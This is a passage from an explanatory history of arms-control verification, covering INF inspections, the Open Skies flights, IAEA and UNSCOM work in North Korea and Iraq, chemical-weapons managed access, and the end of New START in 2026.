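On the evening of 9 March, the factory's managers announced that they would take the wagon away. Peterson protested that they were denying the Americans their treaty rights. At his request they opened the canister for a visual check, and he had photographs taken. Two more missile wagons left that day, also without a scan, after inspectors had examined them by hand.

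James Baker, the American secretary of state, protested to Shevardnadze, and each government sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of talks, they agreed on technical and procedural changes that dealt with the Soviet concerns. According to Harahan, the changes did not reduce what CargoScan could do under the December rules, and it was scanning wagons by the end of March. Harahan was writing the American agency's own account, so a Soviet historian might describe the compromise differently. But Soviet officials let the scanning begin, which suggests that they objected more to how the Americans handled the images than to the measurement.

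### Soviet inspectors at American factories

The United States had no factory like Votkinsk, because it did not make a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. To reciprocate, it let Soviet inspectors monitor a plant near Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made motors for the Pershing II missile until June 1987. They had little reason to expect new Pershing motors there. But the plant belonged to a larger works that made motors for the MX, Trident and Midgetman missiles, none of which the treaty banned, and American officials did not want visitors to learn about them.

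They protected these programmes mainly with a fence. Before the Soviet team arrived, Hercules built a double fence about two miles long round the 185 acres where it had made the Pershing motors. Soviet inspectors could patrol the outside of the fence and watch what came out, but had no right to go inside or look round the rest of the works. All employees and senior managers had training in security and the treaty rules.

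Between 400 and 500 vehicles left the fenced area each week, and the inspectors could observe all of them. Vehicles large enough to carry a Pershing II first stage had to use one exit road. There the inspectors measured the cargo with a tape and a fixed rod to see whether it was longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres. They did not need to know what a smaller object was for. The treaty would have let them install an X-ray machine like CargoScan, but they chose not to.

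The United States set similar limits at its other sites. At Cape Canaveral, Soviet inspectors could visit the former Pershing launch complex, the missile assembly buildings and the road between them. Martin Marietta, which had made Pershing launchers at a plant in Maryland, rehearsed the inspection there several times and briefed more than 4,000 employees. American escorts stayed with the inspectors at every site, and customs officers could search the inspectors' luggage and equipment at the airport.

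These precautions answered many of the fears that American officials had raised in 1987. An inspector could not demand to see a stealth aircraft factory, because it was not on the list. At a listed site, he could not open a cupboard too small to hold any part of a banned missile. The rules that protected American secrets would also have protected a Soviet official who hid something outside the boundary.

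### What the inspectors found

By May 1991, American teams had carried out more than 400 inspections and Soviet teams more than 230. Both sides had used all sixty short-notice inspections the treaty allowed them in the first three years. During the baseline period, inspectors recorded 7,681 of the items on the two lists. They also corrected some of the declared measurements and watched the missiles being destroyed until none on the lists remained.

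Harahan reports no case in which inspectors found a hidden missile. This is strong evidence that both governments destroyed what they had declared, since inspectors from the other side counted the weapons and watched their destruction. It is weaker evidence that neither government kept anything back, because a government hiding missiles would have had good reason to keep them away from listed bases, where inspectors might arrive nine hours after naming the site.

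One group of missiles was missing from the lists. In March 1990 the East German government disclosed that it had SS-23s, a Soviet missile banned by the treaty, and it emerged that Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too. Moscow said the missiles belonged to its allies because it had transferred them before signing the treaty. American officials accused the Soviet Union of negotiating in bad faith. American inspectors had been travelling to East Germany and Czechoslovakia since July 1988, but could enter only the listed Soviet sites. The inspections had worked as the treaty required without revealing missiles that the United States cared about.

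### The 9M729 and the end of the treaty

The treaty's inspections ended in May 2001, thirteen years after it took effect. The ban on the missiles had no end date, so from then on the United States and Russia relied on their own intelligence to check compliance. The Special Verification Commission could still meet when one side had a complaint.

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile. It later identified the missile as the 9M729. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, said that Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to shorter distances.

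Each test might have looked legal by itself. The treaty let a country test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, and it did not ban missiles with a range below 500 kilometres. According to Coats, Russia had combined the two kinds of test to develop a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher. To reach this conclusion, American analysts had to know that both kinds of test used the same missile.

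Russia denied the charge. In January 2019 its officials showed a canister and launcher to journalists and foreign military officers in Moscow, and said the missile could fly no more than 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away, arguing that a display could not prove a missile's range. They were right, because range depends partly on the engine and the amount of fuel, which nobody can judge by looking at a closed canister. Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty by placing missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles.

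The United States did not publish the intelligence that would have let outsiders check its claim, so they had to decide how far to trust the American government. The NATO allies, who had received secret briefings, supported the claim in December 2018. Their support makes it more credible, though they relied partly on American evidence. Eisenhower had faced a similar problem with the secret U-2 photographs in 1956.

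The old inspections would probably not have settled the dispute over the 9M729 missile even if they had continued after 2001. Inspectors at Votkinsk watched a factory that assembled ballistic missiles, but a design bureau in Yekaterinburg developed the 9M729. Short-notice teams could visit only the sites on the old lists, and they had no way to measure how far a missile could fly. A new agreement might have let Americans examine the missile's fuel tanks or watch a test flight, but Washington and Moscow did not reach one. The United States announced in October 2018 that it would leave the treaty, gave formal notice the following February, and withdrew on 2 August 2019.

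## How the 1992 Open Skies Treaty worked

The INF Treaty let inspectors into listed sites only. The Open Skies Treaty, which some two dozen countries signed in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, let foreign aircraft photograph any point in a member's territory, but nobody on board could open a missile shelter or measure what was inside.

### Why Bush revived the idea

President George H. W. Bush proposed the flights in a speech at Texas A&M University on 12 May 1989. Both superpowers already had good photographic satellites, so neither needed aircraft to find the other's missile silos. According to a United Nations study, *Open Skies*, Bush wanted to build confidence and to test how far Gorbachev's policy of *glasnost*, or openness, went. A Soviet government that praised openness would find the offer awkward to refuse. The Congressional Research Service (2019) describes the proposal as part of a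 wider American effort to reduce the risk of a military clash in Europe as the Cold War division broke down.

Bush's staff first considered an arrangement between only Washington and Moscow. Brian Mulroney, the Canadian prime minister, urged Bush to include the allies on both sides. Most European governments had no satellites of their own and saw only what a superpower chose to show them, so including them gave the flights a use that American and Soviet satellites did not have.

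The offer also meant opening the United States to Soviet-bloc flights. In the summer of 1989 the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies cautiously concluded that the country could tolerate about one a week, given enough notice. Two years earlier, many of the same institutions had resisted letting Soviet inspectors go anywhere they liked. Flights were probably easier to accept because only the roof of a stealth aircraft factory is visible from the air, whereas an inspector might see the production line.

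### What the negotiators disputed

Delegations from NATO and the Warsaw Pact met in Ottawa in February 1990 and in Budapest that spring, and agreed on very little. Western governments wanted a wide range of sensors. The Soviet delegation would accept only ordinary cameras and radar that could not distinguish objects less than ten metres apart, partly because it feared the West's lead in technology. The final treaty permitted four kinds of sensor, limited the resolution of each, and required every instrument to be commercially available to all members.

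The Soviet Union also wanted to close some areas for national security, but even its allies would not support this. Moscow then asked that aircraft stay above 10,000 metres over nuclear power stations, chemical plants and large cities. The final treaty let a host country restrict a flight only for safety, and it did not exempt military bases.

The argument about whose aircraft to use had begun at the Stockholm talks in the mid-1980s, where Soviet officials feared that a foreign aircraft might carry hidden instruments. The Stockholm Document left the choice to the two governments involved and had no rule for settling disagreements. In 1990 James Baker and Eduard Shevardnadze, the American and Soviet foreign ministers, agreed that the Soviet Union would open its whole territory to flights if any host country could require visitors to use its aircraft. Diplomats called this the taxi option.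 Western governments accepted it on condition that the host's aircraft carried a full set of sensors working at the permitted limits.

Moscow wanted every member to have equal access to the pictures from the flights from the beginning, while several Western governments were unenthusiastic. Soviet officials probably expected Western cameras to be better and wanted access to the pictures they took.

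A separate treaty then made the flights more valuable. In November 1990 the same countries signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. Before signing, the Soviet Union had moved about 57,300 pieces of equipment east of the Urals, where CFE inspectors could not go. Countries with satellites could still watch this equipment. Most of the treaty's members had no satellites, but flights over Siberia would let them look for themselves.

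The two sides were still far apart in the summer of 1991. Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the German foreign minister, wrote to Moscow proposing that the talks resume. In August, a group of Soviet hardliners tried and failed to overthrow Gorbachev. Pál Dunay, who advised the Hungarian delegation and co-wrote the account in *Open Skies*, thinks the failed coup changed everything. When negotiators met in Vienna in September, the Soviet delegates had no new instructions but behaved as if concessions were on the way. The negotiators finished the text six months later, by which time Russia, Ukraine and Belarus had taken the Soviet Union's place.

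### One flight, from notice to negatives

Suppose Norway wants to photograph military bases in northern Russia from its own aircraft. The treaty, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), sets out the procedure.

Norway notifies Russia at least 72 hours before its aircraft arrives, and tells every other member at the same time. The notice lists the crew, the aircraft and the approximate length of the flight, but not the route. Russia has 24 hours to acknowledge the notice and say whether it will use the taxi option.

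The aircraft flies in with its sensors under covers that can be removed only from outside, so nobody can take pictures on the way. Russian specialists check the covers and may then inspect the aircraft and its instruments for anything the treaty forbids, such as equipment for intercepting radio signals.

The Norwegians now hand over a mission plan showing the route and must wait at least 24 hours before taking off. Russia has four hours to accept the plan or propose changes. It can point out that artillery will be firing under part of the route, for example, but it must then stop the firing or suggest another time, altitude or path. Its changes may not put any place out of view. If the two sides still disagree after eight hours, Norway can go home without using up one of its flights.

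The aircraft has to fly directly from one agreed point to the next. It can't circle over a base or keep crossing its own track, and it must stay ten kilometres from the border of any country outside the treaty. Two Russian flight monitors and an interpreter travel on board, usually with another monitor for each sensor console. The crew may watch the images on a screen to check that the equipment is working but may not transmit them. The visit, from arrival to the end of the flight, can take no more than 96 hours.

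After the plane lands, both sides watch as the crew seals the film in a container. If Norway develops the film at home, it must do so within ten days of leaving Russia, and Russia can send two officials to watch the processing. Norway keeps the original negative and Russia gets a copy. Norway also sends all members a report of where and when each sensor was working. Any member can then buy copies of the pictures.

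These rules dealt with most of what a host might fear from a spy plane, since its own officers saw the route in advance, sat beside the operators and received the same photographs. But they gave the host at least a day to drive a missile launcher into a shed. The flights were therefore better at revealing bases, railway lines and large troop concentrations than at finding a few hidden vehicles.

### What a 30-centimetre limit shows

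The treaty set these limits.

| Sensor | Sharpest permitted resolution | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Film cameras | 30 centimetres | Recognizing vehicles and military buildings by day |
| Video cameras | 30 centimetres | The same, with pictures the crew can see at once |
| Infrared scanner | 50 centimetres | Showing heat, by day or night |
| Radar | 3 metres | Showing large structures through cloud or darkness |

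The treaty measured sharpness differently from photographers' traditional method, so its 30-centimetre limit corresponds to about 60 centimetres by the traditional measure, according to *Open Skies*. The members tested their cameras by flying over a target painted with pairs of black bars on a white background, ranging in width from 50 centimetres to just over six. Ten inspectors from different countries examined the negative, and each picked the smallest pair still visible as two bars. They discarded the highest and lowest answers and averaged the other eight.

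At that sharpness, an analyst can tell a car from a lorry and a lorry from a tank. If each picture point represents 30 centimetres, a tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers about 23 by 12 points, which is enough to show its general shape but not the details of its armour or sights. Analysts can also see an object's height by comparing two overlapping photographs.

The members enforced the limit mainly by making aircraft fly higher, so they did not have to ban good cameras. A camera that could separate bars 20 centimetres wide from 1,000 metres up could separate bars about 30 centimetres wide from 1,500 metres, so crews could not use it below 1,500 metres. The actual calculation also corrected for contrast. Crews often could not take pictures from beneath low cloud, because they would have been below the minimum height for their cameras.

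Infrared scanners could add to what photographs showed by helping to identify which vehicles were in use, because a vehicle whose engine has been running is warmer than one that has stood in the cold for weeks. The treaty barred the scanners until 2006 unless both countries agreed to use them. The radar worked in any weather, but at a resolution of three metres it could show a ship or an airport and not a tank.

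### Who got the flights

Each member had a *passive quota*, the number of flights it had to accept each year, and an *active quota*, the number it could make. A member's active quota could not exceed its passive quota. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus together, which counted as a single group. Germany, France, Britain, Ukraine and several others each had to accept up to 12, and Portugal up to two.

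Almost all members wanted to fly over Russia and Ukraine. For the first years, members capped all quotas at three-quarters of their full size. This left 31 flights over Russia and Belarus, of which they initially assigned 28. The United States took eight, and the other 20 went to Canada, Turkey, Poland, Norway and other European countries, most of which had no photographic satellites. Russia asked for four flights over the United States and 22 over Canada and European members.

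The smaller countries gained most from this arrangement. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* says that the flights let countries without satellites take part in collecting information. Poland, for example, could choose a route over Russia and send its own officers to look. Before the treaty, it would have had to ask an ally for pictures, and the ally might have refused or shared only some of them. A country without a suitable aircraft could borrow one and buy copies of pictures that others had taken.

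### What had changed since 1955

When Khrushchev refused Eisenhower's flights in 1955, the Soviet Union could still hide how small its bomber force was. Satellites had removed most of that secrecy long before 1992. Soviet generals who already assumed that the Americans had photographed every missile silo had less to lose from allowing flights overhead.

The treaty was also safer for the host than Eisenhower's proposal, which allowed unlimited photography and let each side take its pictures home. Under the 1992 treaty, the host knew how sharp the pictures would be and received a copy. The treaty also covered American bases in Germany and Britain, because those countries were members, which partly answered the old Soviet complaint about bases abroad. Moscow had asked for flights over American bases in countries outside the treaty, such as the Philippines, but dropped the request when Washington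 refused.

Political change in Moscow fits the timing of the Soviet change of mind better than satellites alone do. Satellites had been overhead for thirty years when the Soviet delegation went to Ottawa and asked for closed areas. Soviet generals still objected to foreign aircraft, even though satellites could already photograph much of the same ground. Gorbachev's foreign minister offered to open the country in 1990, and the other obstacles disappeared once the coup had failed. Satellites probably left the Soviets with less secrecy to lose by agreeing, and the political change then brought to power people who were willing to agree.

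### The flights and the disputes

The treaty took effect only on 1 January 2002, because Russia, Belarus and Ukraine were slow to ratify it. Before then, members flew about 350 trial missions. Crews photographed Russian missile silos, the White House and the space shuttle's launch site. The cover of a history published by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (1999) shows an American naval station in Florida, photographed from a Russian aircraft in 1997. In June 1999, as American forces in Germany prepared to enter Kosovo, a Russian crew flew over their bases. A flight over Frankfurt airport stopped all other traffic there for about an hour and a half.

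By 2020, members had made more than 1,500 flights under the treaty. American crews had flown over Russia nearly three times as often as Russian crews had flown over the United States. A commission of all the members met monthly in Vienna, according to The Moscow Times (2020). It could decide only by consensus, so a government accused of breaking the rules could block any decision against it.

One lasting dispute concerned Kaliningrad, a Russian region between Poland and Lithuania where Russia kept missiles able to carry nuclear warheads. In 2014 Russia limited flights over the region to 500 kilometres, saying that a Polish aircraft had zigzagged across it and disrupted civil air traffic. The United States called the limit a violation, because the treaty allowed 5,000 kilometres for a flight starting near Moscow and set no separate limit for Kaliningrad. Russia answered that crews could still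 photograph most of the region. If a host can set its own limits, it can later tighten them, but Russia's answer was plausible because Kaliningrad is only about 200 kilometres across.

The dispute over Georgia was about borders. After its war with Georgia in 2008, Russia recognized two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. Because neither had joined the treaty, Russia then applied the treaty's ten-kilometre rule to keep aircraft away from its borders with them. Nearly every other member regarded both regions as part of Georgia, which had joined, so accepting the restriction would have meant accepting Russia's view of the border. Georgia stopped admitting Russian flights in 2012, and in 2018 the dispute prevented members from agreeing on quotas, so almost no flights took place that year.

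In September 2019 Russia also refused part of an American and Canadian flight over a large military exercise, citing air safety. This was perhaps the most serious of the three cases, because watching exercises was one of the treaty's main purposes. The United States had meanwhile restricted Russian flights over Hawaii in response to Russia's limit on flights over Kaliningrad.

### The charge about infrastructure

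American officials also complained about flights that followed the rules. In 2016 Russia asked to replace its film cameras with digital ones, and the head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency told Congress the pictures gave Russia valuable information about American ports, bases and other infrastructure. When Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the American withdrawal in May 2020, he said Russia appeared to be using the images to help aim conventional missiles at such places.

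The treaty allowed crews to photograph infrastructure. The OSCE, the European security organization that hosts the treaty's commission, lists industrial centres, roads, railways and ports among the things crews may observe. Members had to use the pictures only for the treaty's purposes, so using them to choose targets would have been an abuse. But no inspector could find out what a Russian analyst did with a photograph after taking it home, which is another example of the transparency–security trade-off.

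Defenders of the treaty replied that Russia could learn as much from its own satellites or from pictures anyone could buy. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation added that the new cameras mostly replaced film with digital images and gave Russia no new capabilities. This reply is convincing for the location and layout of a port, which hardly change from year to year, but less convincing for processing, because computers can compare and combine digital pictures much more easily than film. However, Russia could scan its film or process satellite pictures in the same way, so ending the flights would have denied it very little.

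### Two withdrawals

The United States left the treaty on 22 November 2020, six months after giving notice. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise in writing that they would not pass pictures of Russia to the United States and would still allow flights over American bases in Europe. Without these promises, the United States might have kept getting pictures of Russia from its allies while American territory stayed closed to Russian flights. Russia did not get the guarantees it wanted. The new American administration decided in May 2021 not to rejoin, and Russia left on 18 December that year.

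The treaty is still in force in 2026, with 32 members. Twenty-eight of them belong to NATO, and the others are Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine. Members can still practise the procedures and photograph floods, but Russia, the country most of them joined to watch, is no longer a member.

### Was it redundant?

The flights were nearly redundant for American intelligence. The government's own satellites took sharper pictures, and using them didn't require three days' notice or Russian monitors.

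Most other members came to need the flights less as commercial satellites improved. According to *Open Skies*, the best commercial satellites in 2004 took pictures at a resolution of about 60 centimetres, while treaty cameras reached 30 centimetres by the same measure. By 2015 an American company was selling satellite pictures at about 30 centimetres. A country without its own satellites could then buy much of what it had once needed a flight to see, although it still depended on a company licensed by the American government.

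The better argument for the flights is that both sides could trust the pictures. If Norway photographed a new Russian missile base, Russian officers were on board and Moscow had a copy from the same negative. Russia could dispute what the picture meant, but it could hardly claim that Norway had forged it. American leaders lacked such evidence for the U-2's findings in 1956 and for their charge against the 9M729 missile in 2018. The treaty gave the pictures only to governments, however, which limited this advantage.

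There is less evidence that the flights eased tensions. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, counts Open Skies among the treaties that made competition between East and West steadier and more predictable. This may be right, but showing it would require records of a government changing its plans after a flight. Governments could also use a flight to send a message. In December 2018, after Russia had seized three Ukrainian naval vessels, the United States and several allies made a special flight over Ukraine, which the Pentagon described as a sign of support.

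Russian troops gathered around Ukraine in the winter of 2021 to 2022, as Russia was leaving the treaty. Newspapers published commercial satellite pictures of their camps, so the public saw more than Open Skies would have shown it. Few governments doubted that the troops were there, but they disagreed about whether Russia would invade, and sharing more photographs would probably not have settled that.

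## What happened to spying once inspectors were admitted

Washington and Moscow went on spying on each other after they let inspectors in. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold Moscow the names of the agency's Soviet agents, and Moscow was still paying him when the FBI arrested him in 1994. By then American inspectors had been living at Votkinsk for more than five years. In February 2001, three months before the INF inspections ended, the FBI caught one of its own agents, Robert Hanssen, selling secrets to Moscow. Inspectors could count the missiles at a listed base, but they had no right to ask what the other side planned to build next or how it would fight.

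In the 1990s intelligence agencies also told international inspectors where to look. In Iraq, American intelligence used the inspectors' work for its own purposes.

### The photographs of Yongbyon

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and so promised not to make nuclear weapons. In 1992 it admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to bombs. North Korea told the inspectors that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, when it extracted a small quantity from damaged fuel rods.

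The inspectors took samples to test this. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from PNNL, an American national laboratory, a former inspector recalls that the North Koreans handed over samples readily because they did not know how much the agency's new methods could reveal. Plutonium and the waste left over from separating it should have matching mixes of isotopes, which are heavier and lighter atoms of the same element. The North Korean samples did not match, and the analyses suggested that the country had separated plutonium several times.

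In April 1993, Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the UN Security Council that the plutonium and the waste were like two gloves from different pairs, so there should be more plutonium and waste somewhere to match them (IAEA, 1993). The samples could not show whether the undeclared plutonium came to grams or kilograms, or where it was.

American satellite photographs suggested where to look. In September 1992 two IAEA officials had visited a building near the plutonium plant at Yongbyon and found a single storey containing some military equipment. Photographs taken during its construction showed a lower storey, since hidden by landscaping, whose layout suggested a nuclear waste store. Other photographs, taken that autumn, showed a second site being covered with earth and planted with trees and shrubs. The agency recognized its layout because inspectors had seen a very similar waste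 site near Baghdad.

It made sense to search for waste. Blix told the council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

On 9 February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of the two undeclared sites. North Korea answered that the sites were military. Later that month, agency staff showed the photographs in a closed session of the board of governors, the member states that oversee the IAEA. The former inspector remembers it as the first presentation of its kind. The board backed the demand without a vote, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

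An intelligence agency can choose which photographs to hand over, so the board had some reason for caution. But the inspectors also had their own evidence, from samples that North Korea had given them. This made the case more convincing than an American accusation alone, such as the one over the 9M729 missile. The inspectors had also cleared another suspected site that September, after a visit convinced them that it had nothing to do with nuclear work.

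The evidence justified the demand for access, but North Korea still refused, even after Blix offered arrangements to protect military secrets. The agency never took its samples, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) shows analysts still studying one of the two sites by satellite thirty years after the refusal.

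### Eavesdropping in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and kept economic sanctions in place until it did. Iraq had to prove that it had complied, according to the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest.

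The inspectors could enter any site in Iraq, declared or not, without notice, and Iraq had no right to refuse. It had just lost a war and had little choice but to accept these terms. The United States had proposed the same "anywhere, anytime" inspections to the Soviet Union in 1987, then decided it could not accept them for itself.

UNSCOM had no spies or satellites, so it borrowed experts and information from governments that did. It needed the help because Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. Inspectors also wanted to know whether Iraqi security forces were moving papers and equipment out of buildings before inspections. In *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported that inspectors had secretly installed equipment in Iraq to pick up those forces' coded radio messages, and that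 the United States had monitored them on and off for nearly three years.

The problem was that the same forces guarded Saddam. Scott Ritter, an American inspector, said his team would "dump" anything it heard about Saddam's personal safety, according to an article in the Global Policy Forum's archive. He and Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first chairman, both said the UN had run the operation. But Ritter said the United States took it over in April 1998, with the approval of Ekeus's successor, Richard Butler, and could soon listen from a remote location. After that, nobody at the UN could be sure what the Americans did with information about Saddam's guards.

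In a second operation, the United States eavesdropped without UNSCOM's knowledge to gather information unrelated to banned weapons, according to a Washington Post report described in the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. An American official told the reporter, Gellman, that the purpose was access to Iraqi military communications and that the United States had not wanted to rely on a multinational body. Ekeus, Butler and Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, denied knowing about the operation.

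The evidence for the second operation is weaker because it comes from unnamed officials and the American government did not confirm it. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known. Coe and Vaynman go further, writing that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

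### What Saddam was protecting

The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam in these years, so he had good reason to worry about what inspectors might learn. Inspectors had to search his palaces because the buildings were large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived there, and a search would show where his guards stood and how to get past them.

The Special Security Office presented the same problem. It was responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes, so inspectors needed to question its officers and enter its buildings, but it also ran Saddam's personal security. Coe and Vaynman report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to palaces, this office or similar places.

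That pattern does not settle his motive, since a government that still had weapons would also least want inspectors in the office that hid them. Recordings of Saddam's meetings, which American forces captured after the 2003 invasion, are better evidence. In them, he and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The strongest evidence is that Iraq had no such weapons left to hide and had suspended its programmes by 1996.

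In February 1998 Annan negotiated a compromise under which diplomats would accompany inspectors into eight presidential sites. The visits went ahead, but Iraq stopped cooperating again later that year. The inspectors left in December, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days. The targets included buildings of the security services that guarded Saddam. Whether or not the planners used information from the inspections to choose targets, the bombing made his fear look reasonable.

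### Obstruction as evidence

American analysts came to assume that Iraq always deceived inspectors, and did so because it had weapons to hide, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010). The assumption was understandable, because Iraq had concealed a biological weapons programme for four years, but the analysts treated obstruction as much stronger evidence of hidden weapons than it was.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Iraq has banned weapons. If Iraq would obstruct a palace inspection 90 per cent of the time if it had them and only 10 per cent of the time if it did not, an obstructed visit should raise her estimate to 90 per cent. But if an Iraq without weapons would still obstruct the visit 80 per cent of the time because Saddam feared a coup, her estimate should rise only to about 53 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much depended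 on understanding that fear. Some American analysts suggested that Saddam might be protecting his regime, but senior officials mostly took his refusals as proof that he had the weapons.

Once American officials had decided that Iraq was hiding weapons, even its attempts to comply looked suspicious. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the United Nations about an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi officer ordered another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they appeared. Powell offered it as proof of concealment. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* reports that a later Pentagon study concluded he had misread it. The Iraqis were clearing away traces of old weapons to avoid suspicion. The interception itself had worked, but American officials misjudged what the words meant.

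The CIA reached a similar view of its own work in a secret 2006 review, which the National Security Archive (2012) obtained. The agency blamed its analysts for not seeing events "through an Iraqi prism", as a paranoid dictatorship would have.

Coe and Vaynman argue that without the transparency–security trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, and the war would not have happened. That is probably too strong, because they also report that Saddam planned to restart his programmes once sanctions ended, which gave him a reason to keep inspectors away from some scientists and records. But the trade-off explains why a government with no banned weapons behaved so much like one that had them.

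### Managed access

Negotiators had already designed a partial answer to this problem for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. They finished the text before most of the trouble in Iraq and were not responding to it, but they faced the same difficulty. A country could make nerve gas in an ordinary chemical plant or store it at almost any military base, so inspectors might have to enter places full of unrelated secrets.

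The convention allows any member to demand a *challenge inspection* anywhere in another member's territory. The request goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority, if it considers the request frivolous or abusive. The host cannot refuse, but it gets at least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival in the country. It may then dispute the boundary of the area to be inspected, but must provide access within 108 hours of the team's arrival. The team can stay for up to 84 hours.

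Inside the boundary, the host can use *managed access* to protect its secrets. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask the inspectors to enter only a certain number of rooms, which they choose at random, and in exceptional cases admit only one inspector to part of a site. It can also limit chemical analysis to checking samples for the chemicals on the convention's lists or their breakdown products. A factory could then prove that a tank had not held nerve gas without revealing the recipe for a new rocket fuel.

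In return, the host has to make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspicion. For example, it might lift one corner of a sheet it has put over a machine, or let an inspector look into a closed room from the doorway. Inspectors can report that the host did not do enough. Unlike a simple right to exclude inspectors, this rule requires the host to offer some other evidence about each thing it hides.

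The rules suit chemical weapons fairly well. A host could remove documents in four and a half days, but nerve gas can leave traces in pipes and drains that are much harder to remove. Managed access would have been less help in one of Saddam's palaces, because covering equipment would not have hidden the position of the guardhouse or the route from the gate to the president's bedroom.

Nobody has tested how well the system would work against a government that was hiding something. In the convention's first quarter-century, OPCW inspectors made thousands of routine visits to declared sites, but no member requested a challenge inspection. After a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to identify the substance, but did not ask for an inspection in Russia.

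Governments probably have several reasons not to demand an inspection. A country that names a suspicious building may reveal how it found out. If the inspectors arrive too late and find nothing, the accused government can claim to have been cleared and may demand an inspection in return. The right to demand inspections might still discourage cheating, but there is very little evidence either way.

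### The end of New START

The United States and Russia used a form of managed access on their nuclear missiles under New START, which they signed in 2010. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and the crew removed its nose cone, leaving the warheads under covers. The inspectors could count the covered objects and check the number against the host's declaration, but they could not see how the warheads were built.

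The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). He also accused the West of helping Ukraine to attack Russian bomber bases. Inspectors would have learned little about those bases beyond what satellites showed, so Putin's objection was probably more political than military. He was still making the old argument that a state should not open its bases to a country that might help an enemy to strike them.

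Russia promised to respect the limits but stopped sending the data that New START required, and the United States soon withheld most of its own. By the time the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the two sides had gone almost six years without an inspection and three without a full exchange of data. The expiry removed the legal limits but barely changed what either government could see.

Each side can still count the other's missile silos from orbit and watch its bomber bases, submarine ports and test ranges. It can listen to test flights, though it may not be able to decode the signals. Russia can also read American military budgets and congressional testimony, which are more informative than their Russian counterparts. Both sides have mainly lost knowledge of individual weapons. Each missile and bomber used to have its own identifying number, and the two governments told each other when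 they moved one, which was especially useful for mobile missiles.

They can also no longer check how many warheads a missile carries, which satellites still cannot show, just as they could not in the 1970s. If a hundred silos hold missiles that can each carry up to four warheads, the total could be between 100 and 400. A rival might learn of added warheads from an intercepted message or a spy, but it can no longer ask to look under a missile's nose cone and count them.

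Some cooperation survives. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. But New START's promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites lapsed with the rest of the treaty. A similar promise remains in a 1974 treaty that limits the size of underground nuclear tests, but it covers only the technical means used to verify that treaty.

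### Talks since February 2026

Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump did not take up the offer and said he wanted a new treaty that included China. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said an extension would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legally possible. He objected that New START left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and all of China's.

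On the day the treaty expired, the United States and Russia agreed to resume the high-level military talks that had stopped in 2021. Axios, an American news site, reported that their negotiators had also discussed observing the limits informally for at least six months. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov replied that an informal extension was hard to imagine but that both sides saw the need to start arms talks quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Six months later there were no such talks, and a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

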